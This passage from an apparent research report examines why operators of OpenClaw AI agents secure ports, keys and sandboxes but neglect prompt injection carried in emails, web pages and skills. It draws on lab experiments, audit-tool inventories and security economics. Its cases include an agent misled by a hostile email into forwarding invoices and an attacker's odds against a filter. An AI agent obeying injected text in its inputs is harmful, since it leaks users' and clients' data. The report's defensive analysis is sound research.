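Abdallah and colleagues also ran an experiment to test whether people spend this way. They gave each of 145 students at a large public university 24 units to divide among the steps of a network, with written instructions explaining how units changed the odds. The students played ten rounds on each of two networks and learned after every round whether the attack had succeeded. They received $5 for taking part. The experimenters then picked one round from each network at random and paid another $7.50 if the student had defended it successfully.

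In the first network, all the attacker's routes passed through one critical step, and the best plan was to put all 24 units there. Only 27% of the students did so. The rest put some units elsewhere, though in some cases only a few. The students learned slowly. From the fifth round on, they put more units on the critical step on average than in the first round, but the researchers estimated the average improvement at only about one unit.

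The second network had a connecting step on which defenders should have spent nothing, whatever their α. Yet 71% of the students spent something on it, which Prelec's formula cannot explain. The researchers compare this spending to naive diversification, the habit of dividing savings evenly among the available funds.

Woods, Abdallah and colleagues (2021), members of the same team, looked at these habits more closely in a related experiment, *Network defense and behavioral biases*. They analysed how 87 students defended five networks, and measured each student's α in a separate task. In the three networks with a shared step, about 40% of the students gave that step fewer units than even a very low α could justify. Some spread their units evenly. Others preferred to stop the attacker near the start or end of the route, although the screen showed the outcome all at once.

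After the researchers allowed for these habits, α still helped predict spending on the shared step in two of the three networks. In a network with one long route and one short one, its effect was the opposite of what they expected. The measure is also doubtful, because when the researchers estimated α from ordinary lottery choices as well, students' two estimates were not significantly correlated.

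Probability weighting therefore seems to be a modest part of the problem. The median student in Woods and colleagues' network task had an α between 0.8 and 0.9, and in the two-route example a defender with that α does almost as well as possible. Spreading defenses evenly looks more harmful. If the defender in that example divided the 3 units equally among the three steps, the attacker's chance of success would be 13.5%.

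None of these students faced a threat more conspicuous than the others, so their mistakes are not evidence that conspicuousness draws effort. *Focality and Asymmetry in Multi-battle Contests* (Chowdhury, Kovenock and colleagues, 2021) tested that directly. Two players each divided 200 tokens among four boxes over 20 rounds. A player's chance of winning a box was their share of the tokens in it. When the boxes were worth the same, the best strategy was to put 25% in each, and players came close. The experimenters then coloured the circle in one box black and left the others white. The colour did not affect the prize, but players put 27.3% of their tokens in that box. They overreacted more when one box was worth slightly more than the rest, giving it 31.7% when the best share was 27.5%. When one box was worth slightly less, they gave it 19.3% instead of 22.5%.

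This is the best evidence here that being conspicuous is enough to attract resources. But the effect of colour was small, at just over two percentage points, and in the second half of the session the average share was down to 26.4%. The result gives little reason to expect that conspicuousness alone would lead people to leave a serious threat almost undefended, though a black circle is a much weaker signal than a week of headlines about leaked keys.

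### From the laboratory to people who run agents

Applying these results to operators is an inference, though the use of students as subjects may be the smaller difficulty. Woods and colleagues cite a review of 13 studies comparing students with professionals, only one of which found that professionals followed economic theory more closely. They also cite a study in which security professionals calculated expected values better than students but still had systematic biases. However, engineering students did better than other students in three of the five networks, and many people who install their own agents have some technical training.

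A greater difficulty is that the students could see the whole network and look up the odds, while an operator has to identify the routes first. An operator who hasn't thought of the route through incoming mail cannot weigh its probability at all. That would be a failure of availability, and it could do more harm than a low α.

The shared step also has no clear counterpart in an attack on an agent. Hostile emails, web pages and documents are separate ways in, but the attacker usually needs the agent to use a tool afterwards. If tool use is the shared step, limiting the agent's tools would protect every route, and working mainly on permissions would be close to the best plan. The model also assumes that effort is equally effective on every step. In the two-route example, the defender should abandon the shared step only if effort there is less than half as effective as on the branches. The attack-graph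 results show that people can misallocate a security budget, but not that operators spend too little of theirs on defending against hostile data.

Another objection is that prompt injection is already fairly well known. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned about it, and the OpenClaw users in the York study knew of it, yet little of their advice was about incoming content. If awareness of a threat were enough to attract protection, one would expect more such advice. The view fits the Chinese developers better, since only one of the 28 mentioned prompt injection without being asked about it.

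A supporter could reply that the availability heuristic depends on remembering cases of an attack, not just knowing its name, and that an operator may have read many warnings about injection without hearing of a single victim. This defence is reasonable, but nobody seems to have checked it. Researchers could test it by asking operators which incidents they remember and how likely they think each kind of attack is, and then inspecting their installations.

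A rival explanation is that operators respond more to whether they can see a control's result than to how famous the threat is. An operator can confirm that a port is closed, but after adding an email filter cannot tell whether it works or no one has attacked. If operators respond mainly to fame, a well-known injection attack should lead them to do more about incoming content, but if they respond mainly to visible results, it should lead them to change whatever settings they can check. The Reddit advice looks more like the second response. So does the fall in exposed OpenClaw installations after the publicity of early 2026, if the fall was real, because those warnings came with patches to install and settings to change.

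The students improved slowly even though they saw the result of every round. Operators get far less feedback about the data their agents read, so they probably learn even more slowly.

But visible results cannot explain everything either. The owners of the agents NVIDIA attacked relied most often on system prompts, which they had no simple way to check. Thousands of OpenClaw users also left their gateways open to the internet, even though the threat and the result of fixing it were both about as conspicuous as possible.

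## The view that tools and checklists define what operators look for

OpenClaw's audit command prints a list of problems, so operators don't have to work out alone what could go wrong. OpenClaw's developers write that the default settings leave an operator "in good shape", and that this one command shows whether an installation has drifted from them. The GitHub guide *explain openclaw* tells beginners "If you only do one security thing, do this", and gives the audit command with automatic repairs switched on.

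The second explanation is that operators treat a checklist like this as the whole job, and protect only what their tools can name, check and fix. This is right only if people choose precautions based on a mental model of how someone could attack a system, and if their tools supply much of that model. Research on home users and machine-learning engineers supports the first condition fairly well, but the evidence for the second is mostly the contents of the tools.

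### Acting on the attack one can picture

*Folk Models of Home Computer Security* (Wash, 2010) describes eight mental models of security threats that home users relied on, four of viruses and four of hackers. People used these models to decide which security software to run and which expert advice to follow, and to justify ignoring advice. Wash thinks botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, are so hard to eliminate partly because the models don't account for them. For example, someone who thinks a virus always damages the computer it infects has no reason to look for one on a computer that works.

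In *Too Much Knowledge?*, Wash and Rader later surveyed a large representative sample of American internet users. Many had only weak beliefs about viruses and hackers, and these people were the least likely to report taking precautions. Having only a vague idea of an attack may therefore be as much of a problem as having a wrong one.

People who build machine-learning systems are closer to the operators of agents, because an attacker can harm their systems through data alone, for example by poisoning, which means tampering with the examples a model learns from. In *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2021) interviewed 15 people at European start-ups with fewer than 200 employees. Each participant drew their system and discussed how someone might attack it. The interviewers brought up particular attacks only at the end,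 when they asked how those attacks would work on that system.

Several participants interpreted attacks through data as break-ins. One said of poisoning that "you would have to get through the Google cloud infrastructure", although the attacker would only have had to upload data as an ordinary user. Another saw the word "backdoor" and thought of tampered Python modules, but in this field it means a hidden pattern that makes a model give an answer the attacker chose. A third began with inputs designed to fool the model and ended up talking about keys.

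Thirteen of the 15 participants mentioned a defence. All 13 named an ordinary one, such as encryption, passwords or sandboxing. Eight named something that also hinders attacks on the model, though they often had it for other reasons. Three, for instance, kept a person in the loop, but not to stop attackers. Seven doubted that anyone would have the motive or the ability to attack their model, and four thought the problem was somebody else's responsibility.

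These people could distinguish the two kinds of security to some extent, since they took ordinary threats for granted but were sceptical about attacks on models. Their scepticism may have been reasonable. Bieringer and colleagues suggest that harmful attacks on models might still have been rare, although one participant had seen plenty of criminals exploit gaps in an AI system to commit fraud. The survey *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) also found that ordinary threats seemed to worry practitioners more than attacks on models, and that incidents involving such attacks were less common.

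In *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers, recruited through the freelancing site Upwork, to learn why practitioners seldom defend their models against attacks. Almost none had tested a model against attacks before releasing it, or had considered doing so, and none monitored their models for attacks afterwards. They knew how to test and monitor ordinary software, but those methods did not extend to attacks on models. They also lacked defences ready to use in a product, and most material on the subject was in research papers.

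This supports the view, because the practitioners tested what they had tests for. But Mink and colleagues also found obstacles that better tools would not have removed. Employers almost never required anyone to learn about these attacks, and it was often unclear whether the security team or the machine-learning team was responsible for the model.

### Firewalls and training in small firms

A similar imbalance exists outside AI. *A Large-Scale Interview Study on Information Security*, by Huaman, von Skarczinski and colleagues, reports telephone interviews with representatives of 5,000 German companies between August 2018 and early 2019. Most of the companies had adopted many of the technical measures, but only about half ran security training, regular risk analyses or emergency drills that involved all their staff.

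A firewall cannot stop an employee from acting on a fraudulent email, so training is the nearest thing these companies have to a defence of the data channel. It is much easier for a manager to check that a firewall is on than to know whether a training session worked. A preference for measures that can be checked would explain the difference in adoption, but training also takes up everybody's time, and that might explain it on its own.

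The study left out companies with fewer than ten employees, so it included no one like the two partners with the invoice assistant. It also deliberately oversampled larger companies, so those with at least 500 employees made up 10% of the sample but less than 2% of the companies it was drawn from.

### What three OpenClaw tools check

OpenClaw's audit catalogue has 123 entries, and other developers have published similar tools. MikeeBuilds, in *ClawPinch*, lists 63 checks, and CoChat's *Carapace For OpenClaw* applies 24 rules to the configuration file. Sorted by what each check examines, the three lists look like this:

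| What the check examines | OpenClaw's audit | ClawPinch | Carapace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime: files, sandbox, software versions, what the tools may do | 31 | 16 | 12 |
| Network: ports, proxies and remote interfaces | 27 | 13 | 3 |
| Credentials: keys, passwords and where they are stored | 18 | 12 | 2 |
| Add-on code: plugins and skills | 21 | 18 | 1 |
| Senders: who may message the agent, and where their messages go | 19 | 1 | 2 |
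| Data: whether the agent can fetch outside content | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Data: what emails, web pages and documents contain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 123 | 63 | 24 |

The runtime, the network and the credentials account for 62% of the checks in OpenClaw's audit, 65% in ClawPinch and 71% in Carapace. Some checks fit more than one row. For example, a configuration file that every user can read is a runtime fault, but it counts here under credentials because it may expose tokens. These choices don't affect the row for the contents of emails, pages and documents. OpenClaw's developers describe their list of checks as "not exhaustive", so the audit may include a few checks that the list omits.

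OpenClaw's audit does inspect some material written by strangers. With an extra option, it scans the code of plugins and skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that add abilities to the agent. It reads up to 500 files from each and warns the operator if it leaves any out. But the scan looks for dangerous code, and an email carrying a prompt injection usually contains only ordinary sentences.

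The catalogue lists 15 problems that the command can repair automatically, and all of them are loose file permissions. An operator who relies on automatic repairs will therefore improve the part of the system that was already easiest to inspect.

Carapace also scores each installation, starting at 100 and subtracting 25 points for a critical fault, such as a gateway without authentication, 10 for a serious one and 5 for a moderate one. The lowest class subtracts 2 points and contains only one rule, which applies if the agent can search the web or fetch pages. An installation that can read any page on the web but has no other faults would score 98, which is an A. The invoice assistant in the invented example might well have scored 100 with its web tools switched off, because none of the 24 rules concerns email.

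CoChat's developers clearly know about prompt injection. They class an agent's ability to change its own configuration as a critical fault, because an injection could use it to undo all the other protections. But the operator encounters this threat as a setting to change.

Written guides include a little more about content. *From Clawdbot to Moltbot to OpenClaw* (2026), by Tenable, which sells security scanners, recommends six steps. One is to reduce the risk of prompt injection by giving only trusted people and channels access to the agent, and another is to run OpenClaw's audit. OpenClaw's documentation has nine pages on hardening an installation, one of them about prompt injection. There, OpenClaw's developers advise operators to keep web search and page fetching off for agents with other tools unless the agents need them. But none of the 123 listed checks raises a warning just because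 those functions are on.

A support thread, *Prompt Injection via Telegram pipeline*, shows how a question about content can get an answer about settings. An operator had found injected text in incoming messages, apparently from forwarded emails, and asked how to clean or flag such messages before they reached the agent. The reply endorsed a precaution the operator had already taken, using a separate agent with few tools to read untrusted content. It also recommended the audit, which catches cases of "oops I left something open".

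### Why a port can pass a test and an email cannot

A program can test a port by trying to connect to it. The result depends only on how the operator has set up the machine and its network, and anyone who repeats the test will get the same result. If a port is open and should not be, the obvious fix is to close it. An attacker can't open a closed port by repeatedly trying to connect.

An email is different in each of these respects. Its wording may not show whether it is hostile, and an attacker can keep changing the wording until a filter lets it through. The test also has to run on every new message, because a clean result for one is no evidence that later ones are safe.

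Even a good filter would not give the operator a list that they could finish. Suppose a filter catches 95% of hostile emails and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones, and one email in 10,000 is hostile. Out of 10,000 emails, the operator would have to read about 101 flagged ones to find at most one attack, and the filter would still miss one attack in 20.

Tools that scan skills have a similar problem. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) cites an analysis in which three scanners examined 67,453 skills submitted to OpenClaw's public marketplace. For more than 80% of the skills that any scanner called malicious, the other two disagreed, and all three agreed on only 0.69%. The scanners looked for different things, one mainly for known malware and another for risky meanings in the text. By contrast, three programs testing the same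 port at the same moment should hardly ever disagree.

But a tool can check whether hostile text could reach the agent without having to recognise that text. Snyk's *openclaw* (2026), an automated review of a skill for running OpenClaw, raised a medium-severity warning because, according to the skill's documentation, the agent would take in emails and web requests from outside and act on them.

A rough test for Willison's lethal trifecta also looks possible, because Carapace already supports rules that apply only when several settings are true at once. But nearly every agent in the AI Risk Quadrant would have failed it. Operators would probably learn to ignore a warning they could clear only by giving up something they want the agent to do.

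So such checks are missing partly because developers have chosen not to include them. They cannot offer a reliable test for hostile text, but they could tell operators more about how it reaches the agent.

### Whether the tools lead or follow

Developers may have written checks for problems that operators were already worried about, so the contents of these tools don't show that the tools shaped operators' priorities. ClawPinch has separate checks for three published flaws in OpenClaw, and it includes signatures from ClawHavoc, a well-known campaign that put hundreds of malicious skills on the marketplace. If developers choose checks in response to the news, conspicuous threats explain both the tools and the operators' priorities.

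Still, a checklist built from another list can have the same gaps. Carapace downloads more than 80 published security advisories and turns each into a check on the installed version. An advisory usually describes a fault in the code that an update can fix. OpenClaw's guidance on assessing risks lists "Prompt injection alone proves auth bypass" as a common misreading. The guidance is correct, since misleading a model is not the same as getting past a login. But if a report shows only that an email misled the model, there may be no faulty code to fix, in which case there will be no advisory and no new check. This might help explain why the GitHub issues in the York study were mostly about input validation, while the Reddit posts tended to be about prompt injection.

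Another objection is that operators who want to scan incoming text can already do so. In *ClawKeeper*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared their own security system with seven open-source tools for OpenClaw, using seven kinds of attack. Three of the tools handled prompt injection, and no more than three handled any other kind of attack. In 20 test cases, the three stopped between 45% and 65% of the injections. The paper's two comparisons each list three tools with such a defence, but the lists differ.

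The tests used a version of OpenClaw from March 2026, and the York researchers collected posts until July, so some scanners for hostile text were available during much of that period. A simple lack of tools therefore cannot explain why little of the advice on Reddit concerned the content that agents read.

This objection does not rule out a weaker version of the view. The built-in audit reaches operators who have never thought about prompt injection, while an add-on reaches only people who go looking for it and already have the threat in mind. The audit would be the natural place for those other operators to learn about prompt injection. An audit also gives operators an end point, such as an empty list or a high score, which a filter for hostile text cannot.

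A high score can make operators think they have dealt with more of the problem than they have. SecureClaw, an add-on from Adversa AI, offers more than 25 checks and a score out of 100, but the company warns that "No product can fully solve prompt injection". Adversa AI's co-founder, Alex Polyakov, complains in Help Net Security's *SecureClaw* that most of the OpenClaw security tools he has seen "solve one piece of the problem". He has a product to sell, but Liu and colleagues also found that none of the seven tools covered more than three of their seven kinds of attack.

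Companies also neglect hostile content when nobody is working through a checklist. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) analysed 407 system prompts, the standing instructions that companies give their models, from 62 vendors. About 58% of the words dealt with tools and procedures, and about 0.2% with the boundary between trusted instructions and outside content. These percentages are rough because the automatic classifier labelled only 35 of 48 trial passages correctly, and a low percentage may not mean neglect, since a warning about outside content can be short. However, only 35 of the vendors used any of the five protective techniques the study checked for, and most of those just told the model to keep its instructions secret.

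A company writes a system prompt from scratch, so an audit tool's list is unlikely to be the cause here. The evidence is limited, since most of these prompts were leaked or reconstructed and the vendors may protect their models in other ways. But it suggests that people think first about making an agent work, whether or not they have a checklist.

The view also doesn't easily explain the thousands of exposed gateways. All three tools class a gateway without authentication as a critical fault, and Tenable was already recommending OpenClaw's audit in early 2026. Presumably, many owners of unprotected gateways had never run the audit or had ignored its output. Zheng and colleagues argue that non-technical users don't recognise the risks, don't know the remedies, and lack the skill to apply them. A command that finds and repairs faults can help with all three problems, but only once the operator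 has decided that security is worth some time.

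## The view that costs, uncertainty and liability explain the pattern

The third explanation is that operators neglect hostile text because defending against it would cost them more than they expect to lose. On this view, an operator who decides that security is worth only an hour may be right.

The two partners with the invoice assistant illustrate how strong this case can be. Closing a port takes them a minute. Limiting the assistant to approved correspondents would lose them enquiries from new customers every week, and somebody would have to maintain the list. In return they would be safe from an attack that has never happened to anyone they know. If it happened, their clients would bear part of the loss, since the invoices contain the clients' bank details. The model's developer might also make the attack much harder before anyone tries it on them, at no cost to the partners.

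### Waiting to see which route attackers take

Böhme and Moore (2010), in *The Iterated Weakest Link*, ask whether it can be rational to leave known weaknesses open. Their model has one defender and one attacker:

- The attacker can reach the defender's asset by n routes. Each route has a defence that blocks it, and the defender knows what each defence costs.
- Each route also costs the attacker something to use. The attacker knows these costs, but the defender has only estimates. The symbol σ stands for how far the true costs tend to differ from the estimates.
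- In each round, the defender chooses which defences to pay for. The attacker then takes the cheapest route still open, if the attack is profitable.
- The defender learns which route the attacker used and can block it in the next round.

In their numerical example there are 25 routes, and a successful attack costs the defender $25,000. The defender expects the cheapest route to cost the attacker $15,000, the next $16,000, and so on. Eleven routes therefore cost $25,000 or less, and a defender who is certain of the costs blocks eleven. Uncertainty changes the best plan:

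| Uncertainty (σ) | Best number of defences with only one chance to buy | Rounds with an attack | Best number at the start if the defender can add more later | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

A defender who can buy defences only once adds an extra one to be safe when slightly uncertain, but gives up when very uncertain. A defender who can add more later starts with fewer and lets the attacker reveal the weak points. When uncertainty (σ) is 1, this second defender suffers more attacks but earns a 52.8% return on security spending, compared with 31.2% for the defender who can buy only once.

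Böhme and Moore's real-world example is British payment cards. When the banks replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops fell. Criminals moved to cash machines abroad, which lacked the new protection, and to purchases where nobody presents a card. The banks had expected fraud in shops to fall, but they had not expected criminals to move so quickly. Many banks later issued PIN readers for online payments.

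This example applies the model to the partners' invoices, using invented figures. An attacker gains $1,000 from a successful attack by any route, and the partners lose $1,000.

| Route | Cost to the attacker, as the partners estimate it | True cost to the attacker | Cost to the partners of blocking it, per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed port | $100 | $100 | $50 |
| Stolen key | $500 | $700 | $150 |
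| Hostile text | $1,100 | $300 | $400 |

1. In the first round, the partners close the port and protect the key, for $200. They leave hostile text alone because they think an attacker would probably spend more on it than the attack would bring in. They are wrong about the order of the routes. The attacker sends an email, and the partners lose $1,000.
2. In the second round, they also restrict what the assistant may do with mail, which brings their spending to $600. Every profitable route is now closed, so nobody attacks.
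3. In the third round, the partners could save $400 by lifting the restriction, since the last round was quiet. But they now know that this route is profitable, so they would expect to lose another $1,000. They pay $600 again.

Altogether the partners pay $2,400, when blocking all three routes from the start would have cost $1,800. But if their estimate had been right, waiting would have cost only $600. Waiting therefore had the lower expected cost if the chance that hostile text was unprofitable was above one in three, and the partners thought it was above one in two.

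After the first round, the partners have secured the runtime and the credentials but neglected the data, which is the pattern this report asks about. Nothing conspicuous distracted them, and no checklist led them to stop there. If real operators reason like this, their neglect should end once attacks through the data become frequent enough for them to notice.

### How much to spend, and on what

Small operators may also have little reason to spend much on any defence. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information, such as a customer list. The firm chooses its spending z to make this sum as small as possible:

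S(z, v) × L + z

L is the loss from a breach multiplied by the chance that anyone attempts one. The chance that an attempt succeeds is v if the firm spends nothing more on security, and S(z, v) if it spends z more. Each extra dollar reduces that chance by less than the dollar before. The firm should stop spending when another dollar would reduce the expected loss by only a dollar.

For two broad classes of the function S, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best amount to spend is never more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss vL. In the earlier example, the mail attack had a 3% chance of costing the partners $5,000. Their expected loss was $150, so they should spend at most about $55 on preventing it. The two partners' free afternoon is probably worth more than that. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) acknowledges that the ceiling does not hold for every possible S.

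A more vulnerable system doesn't always justify more spending on security. *Investing in Cybersecurity* describes an invented manufacturer that divides a budget among sets of data, spending each additional million dollars on a set only if it saves at least a million. A set worth $100 million with a 20% chance of a breach gets $4 million, while an equally valuable set with an 80% chance gets $3 million, because in this example protection works fastest where the vulnerability is greatest. Gordon and Loeb also describe the opposite case, in which very vulnerable information is so expensive to protect that a firm should concentrate on moderately vulnerable information. An operator could argue that an agent reading email from strangers is also this vulnerable and expensive to protect.

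But the partners cannot use the Gordon-Loeb result to divide their effort among the port, the key and the mail. In their original model, Gordon and Loeb assume a single threat to each set of information, while all three routes lead to the same invoices. The partners could extend the later rule and put each dollar into whichever route gives the largest reduction in loss, but that requires an estimate of S for each route, and nobody has a good one for hostile text. Gordon and Loeb also assume that a firm can bring the chance of a breach as close to zero as it likes by spending enough. That is reasonable for a strict limit on whom the assistant may write to, but doubtful for a filter.

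### Preventing an attack or limiting the loss

Some of what looks like neglect may be a choice to limit the damage instead. Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, in *Secure or Insure?*, distinguish protection, which lowers the chance that an attack succeeds, from self-insurance, which reduces the loss if it does. A firewall is protection and a backup is self-insurance. For one owner acting alone, their formula for the expected outcome reduces to:

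U = M − pL(1 − s)(1 − e) − be − cs

The owner starts with money M and faces an attack with probability p and loss L. The levels of protection e and self-insurance s each run from 0 to 1. Full protection costs b and full self-insurance costs c. Either one removes the whole expected loss pL, so the owner should buy only the cheaper one, and only if it costs less than pL.

A scoped credential is mostly self-insurance against hostile text, because it only reduces how much the partners can lose. If restricting the assistant's mail costs them $400 and a scoped credential costs $150, they may sensibly choose the credential. The forum advice about permissions and isolation could therefore be a considered response to prompt injection, even when the person giving it never mentions injection.

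Real self-insurance protects less than the formula implies. The partners' token already had narrow permissions, but it still let the assistant forward a year of invoices. Backups can restore invoices that an agent deletes, but they can't make an invoice private again after a stranger has read it. Self-insurance also benefits only the person who adopts it, so the partners' backups don't make their clients any safer.

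Protection often benefits other people, so each person has a reason to leave it to someone else. In one of the paper's games, everyone's safety depends on the average effort of N participants. Full protection can then be stable only if each participant's expected loss is more than N times the cost of protecting. Reporting hostile messages to improve a filter that 100 operators share roughly fits this game. An operator acting selfishly would need an expected loss of over $1,000 to justify spending $10 worth of time on it. If somebody could coordinate all 100, an expected loss of just over $10 each would be enough, provided that self-insurance was not cheaper than protection.

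### When somebody else bears the loss

Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a decision an externality. Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* uses this idea to explain why banks in some countries protected their cash machines badly. When a bank in the United States disputed a customer's complaint, it had to prove the customer wrong, but in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud even though they spent less on security. Liability seems to have affected what the banks spent their money on as well as how careful they were.

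The same problem appears when attackers use one person's computer to attack someone else. *Managing Online Security Risks* (Varian, 2000) described how vandals took over poorly protected university computers and used them to shut down Yahoo. This was only a nuisance for the universities, and Varian argued that they would secure their networks better if they were liable for some of the damage. Anderson, drawing on Varian, suggested that someone might pay $100 for software to protect their own computer but not even $1 to stop it from being used against Amazon.

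An agent can harm outsiders in more ways than a hijacked computer can, because it acts on accounts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this the "externality of action". In its example, an agent misreads a supplier's web page and places a bad order. A clerk who misread the page would make one mistake, but the agent places forty bad orders before somebody corrects the page or stops it. The page, the retrieval software, the model, the agent's permission to order and the infrequent checks all contribute to the harm. Without a record linking each action to what the agent had read, a court would find it very hard to divide the blame.

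The partners' clients are outsiders of this kind. Suppose the theft would cost the clients $15,000 on top of the partners' $5,000. With the same 3% chance, the expected loss to everyone is $600, and the 37% ceiling on spending rises from about $55 to about $221. The partners have no selfish reason to spend the difference unless the clients can sue them or take their business elsewhere.

*The Agent Economy* (2026) discusses a rule that would make operators fully liable for what their agents do. It objects that operators would then control their agents tightly and limit what the agents can achieve. Tight control would be an advantage for anyone worried about hostile text. The paper recommends starting with this rule and moving gradually towards compulsory insurance and deposits that pay for damage.

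Externalities don't easily explain why operators secure some layers and neglect others, however. A thief who enters through an open port can steal the same client data as one who sends an email, so an operator who ignores clients' losses should neglect both routes. Liability would explain the difference only if operators expect less blame for a prompt injection. They might, since an open port is plainly the operator's mistake, while an operator whose agent obeyed a hostile email can blame the model's maker. Someone who runs OpenClaw on their own mailbox bears most of the loss themselves, so externalities explain little of the advice on Reddit.

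Operators may also expect the model's maker to solve the problem, much as some of the Chinese developers left security to their platforms. This is partly sensible, because a maker can improve a model once for all its users, and an operator's filter may be obsolete after the next release. But a maker's incentives differ from an operator's. Anderson observed that in markets where the first successful product tends to win, it is rational to ship early and fix security later, and to avoid security features that make developers' work harder.

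An operator buying a separate injection filter cannot easily tell a good one from a bad one. Anderson illustrates this kind of problem with used cars. Suppose half the cars for sale are worth $3,000 and half are worth $1,000, but only the sellers know which is which. A buyer will pay no more than the average, $2,000, and at that price the owners of the good cars won't sell. Similarly, if operators won't pay extra for filter quality they can't verify, developers have little reason to build better filters.

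### A simulation in which free choice ruins everyone

*Voluntary Investment, Mandatory Minimums, or Cyber Insurance* (Hastings and Sethumadhavan, 2025) simulates how companies defend against ransomware when each considers only its own losses. The model starts with 5,000 companies, 50 ransomware gangs and 200 insurers, with wealth, ransoms and recovery costs based on published figures. In each round, a company spends on security, buys insurance or does neither, depending on which gives it the lowest expected loss. Spending 1% of its wealth on security, about the real-world average, gives a company a 28% chance of stopping an attack. Most of that benefit disappears by the next round unless the company keeps paying.

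In all 100 runs, the companies lost everything. Most of them chose to do nothing in the early rounds, so average protection soon fell almost to zero. The gangs made enough money from weak companies to afford attacks on strong ones.

The researchers next required every company to spend a minimum share of its wealth on security in each round:

- With a 1% minimum, the companies still lost everything, though most of the money now went on security instead of ransoms. Enough weak targets remained to keep the gangs in business.
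- With a 2% minimum, average protection passed 70% within about ten rounds, while the gangs were still poor. They could no longer afford to attack, and the companies kept a sizeable part of their wealth. They also spent less on security in total than under the 1% rule.
- With minimums of 3% to 5%, the attacks also stopped, but the companies spent more than they needed to.

Compulsory insurance made almost no difference. Hastings and Sethumadhavan conclude that defenders need better coordination more than they need better decisions.

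The result supports the idea that sensible individual choices can add up to a bad outcome, but the defenders' "perfect play" only minimises their expected loss for the coming round. They judge the danger partly from how many companies lost money in the previous round. Some of the ruin may come from short-sightedness, since they don't plan for later rounds as the defender in Böhme and Moore's model does. The outcome also depends on the assumption that companies never earn anything. If their wealth instead grows by 1% or more per round, the companies thrive with no security at all.

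For operators of agents, the larger limitation is that the simulation treats security as a single quantity. An operator could meet a 2% rule by buying a second sandbox and still let the assistant forward anything to anyone. The simulation is evidence for requiring people to spend more on security, but it doesn't show which protections they should buy.

### When waiting is a mistake

Waiting for an attack makes sense only if the defender survives the first one and learns from it. If the first hostile email in the three-route illustration costs the partners $10,000 because a client leaves for good, they should wait only when they are at least 89% sure that nobody will attack this way. The theft of a list of bank details is also a permanent loss, since no later precaution makes the list secret again.

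Suppose the loss is $1,000 again, but the partners don't notice it. They never add the missing defence, so they lose $1,000 in each of the three rounds and pay $3,600 altogether. Waiting is then the better choice only if they put the chance of no attack above 60%. Attacks through hostile text are particularly likely to go unnoticed, because the only trace may be one more message in the assistant's sent folder. An operator can mistake a year of unnoticed thefts for a year without attacks and conclude that waiting is working.

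The explanation also works only if operators know what they are putting off. Someone who has never heard of prompt injection isn't deciding whether to defend against it, even if they spend exactly what they would have spent after a careful calculation. Many of the Chinese developers seem never to have heard of it. Some of them were short of time or money, or were waiting for a threat to appear, which fits this view, but they were putting off security in general. The Reddit users fit the view better in one respect, because they already knew about malicious emails.

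Cost is a weaker explanation for exposed gateways, since closing one takes little effort and the danger is well known. Perhaps many of the owners were trying OpenClaw on a spare machine with nothing valuable on it. Internet scans can't show whether this is true, because they count gateways without recording what an intruder could steal through them.

People may also fail to follow their incentives even when they try to. In a pilot laboratory test of a security game, Grossklags, Christin and Chuang found that players experimented with their choices, rarely settled on one, and struggled to work out what each factor did. A real operator has more factors to consider and sees fewer results.

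### Telling incentives from misjudgement

A warning campaign would be a poor test of this view. If operators restricted the mail their agents read afterwards, they might have corrected a mistaken belief about the danger or responded sensibly to new information about the odds of an attack.

A better test would compare the defences operators install with their own estimates of how likely and how harmful each attack is, and of how expensive and inconvenient each defence would be. If their choices make sense given those estimates, and the estimates are roughly accurate, incentives are enough to explain the pattern. If the choices make sense but the risk estimates are badly wrong, the problem is that operators misjudge the risk. If the choices are poor even by the operators' own estimates, something else is shaping them, such as habit or a checklist.

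Researchers could also change operators' liability, or the effort that protection takes, without changing the danger or the publicity. A client's contract might make one group of operators liable for leaked invoices, or an agent's developers might give some users a button that approves new correspondents in one click. Operators who had been weighing effort and liability should quickly do more about hostile text. Those who had never thought of the attack should do little, unless the contract or the button brought it to mind.

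The easiest evidence to gather would come from operators who say they are waiting for the first attack to reveal a weak point. Anyone deliberately relying on this needs logs that would show the attack, backups, and a quick way to revoke the agent's keys. Some Reddit users recommend at least the monitoring. Nobody seems to have checked how many of the operators who leave their agents open to hostile text have such logs, or read them.

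## The view that containment should come first because input defences fail

Apart from cost, one reason to skip an email filter is that an attacker can keep sending emails until one gets through. A container that blocks every connection except the one to the mail provider keeps blocking them however many emails the attacker sends. On this view, the last of the four explanations, operators are right to work on isolation, permissions and keys first, because those precautions limit the damage even after an email has misled the model.

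### What a 1% miss rate amounts to

Suppose a filter misses 1% of hostile emails, and every email it misses succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.99^n.

| Attempts | 1 | 10 | 69 | 100 | 300 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one success | 1% | 9.6% | 50% | 63% | 95% | 99.3% |

Real attempts are not independent. An assistant that ignores an email once will probably ignore an identical copy, so an attacker who repeats one message does worse than the formula predicts, while one who learns from each failure does better. The partners' attacker would seldom find out why an email had failed, but they could install a copy of OpenClaw and practise on it. They could also send each email to many people. If an email has a 1% chance of misleading each of 10,000 assistants, it will mislead 100 of them on average, whether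 or not the outcomes are independent.

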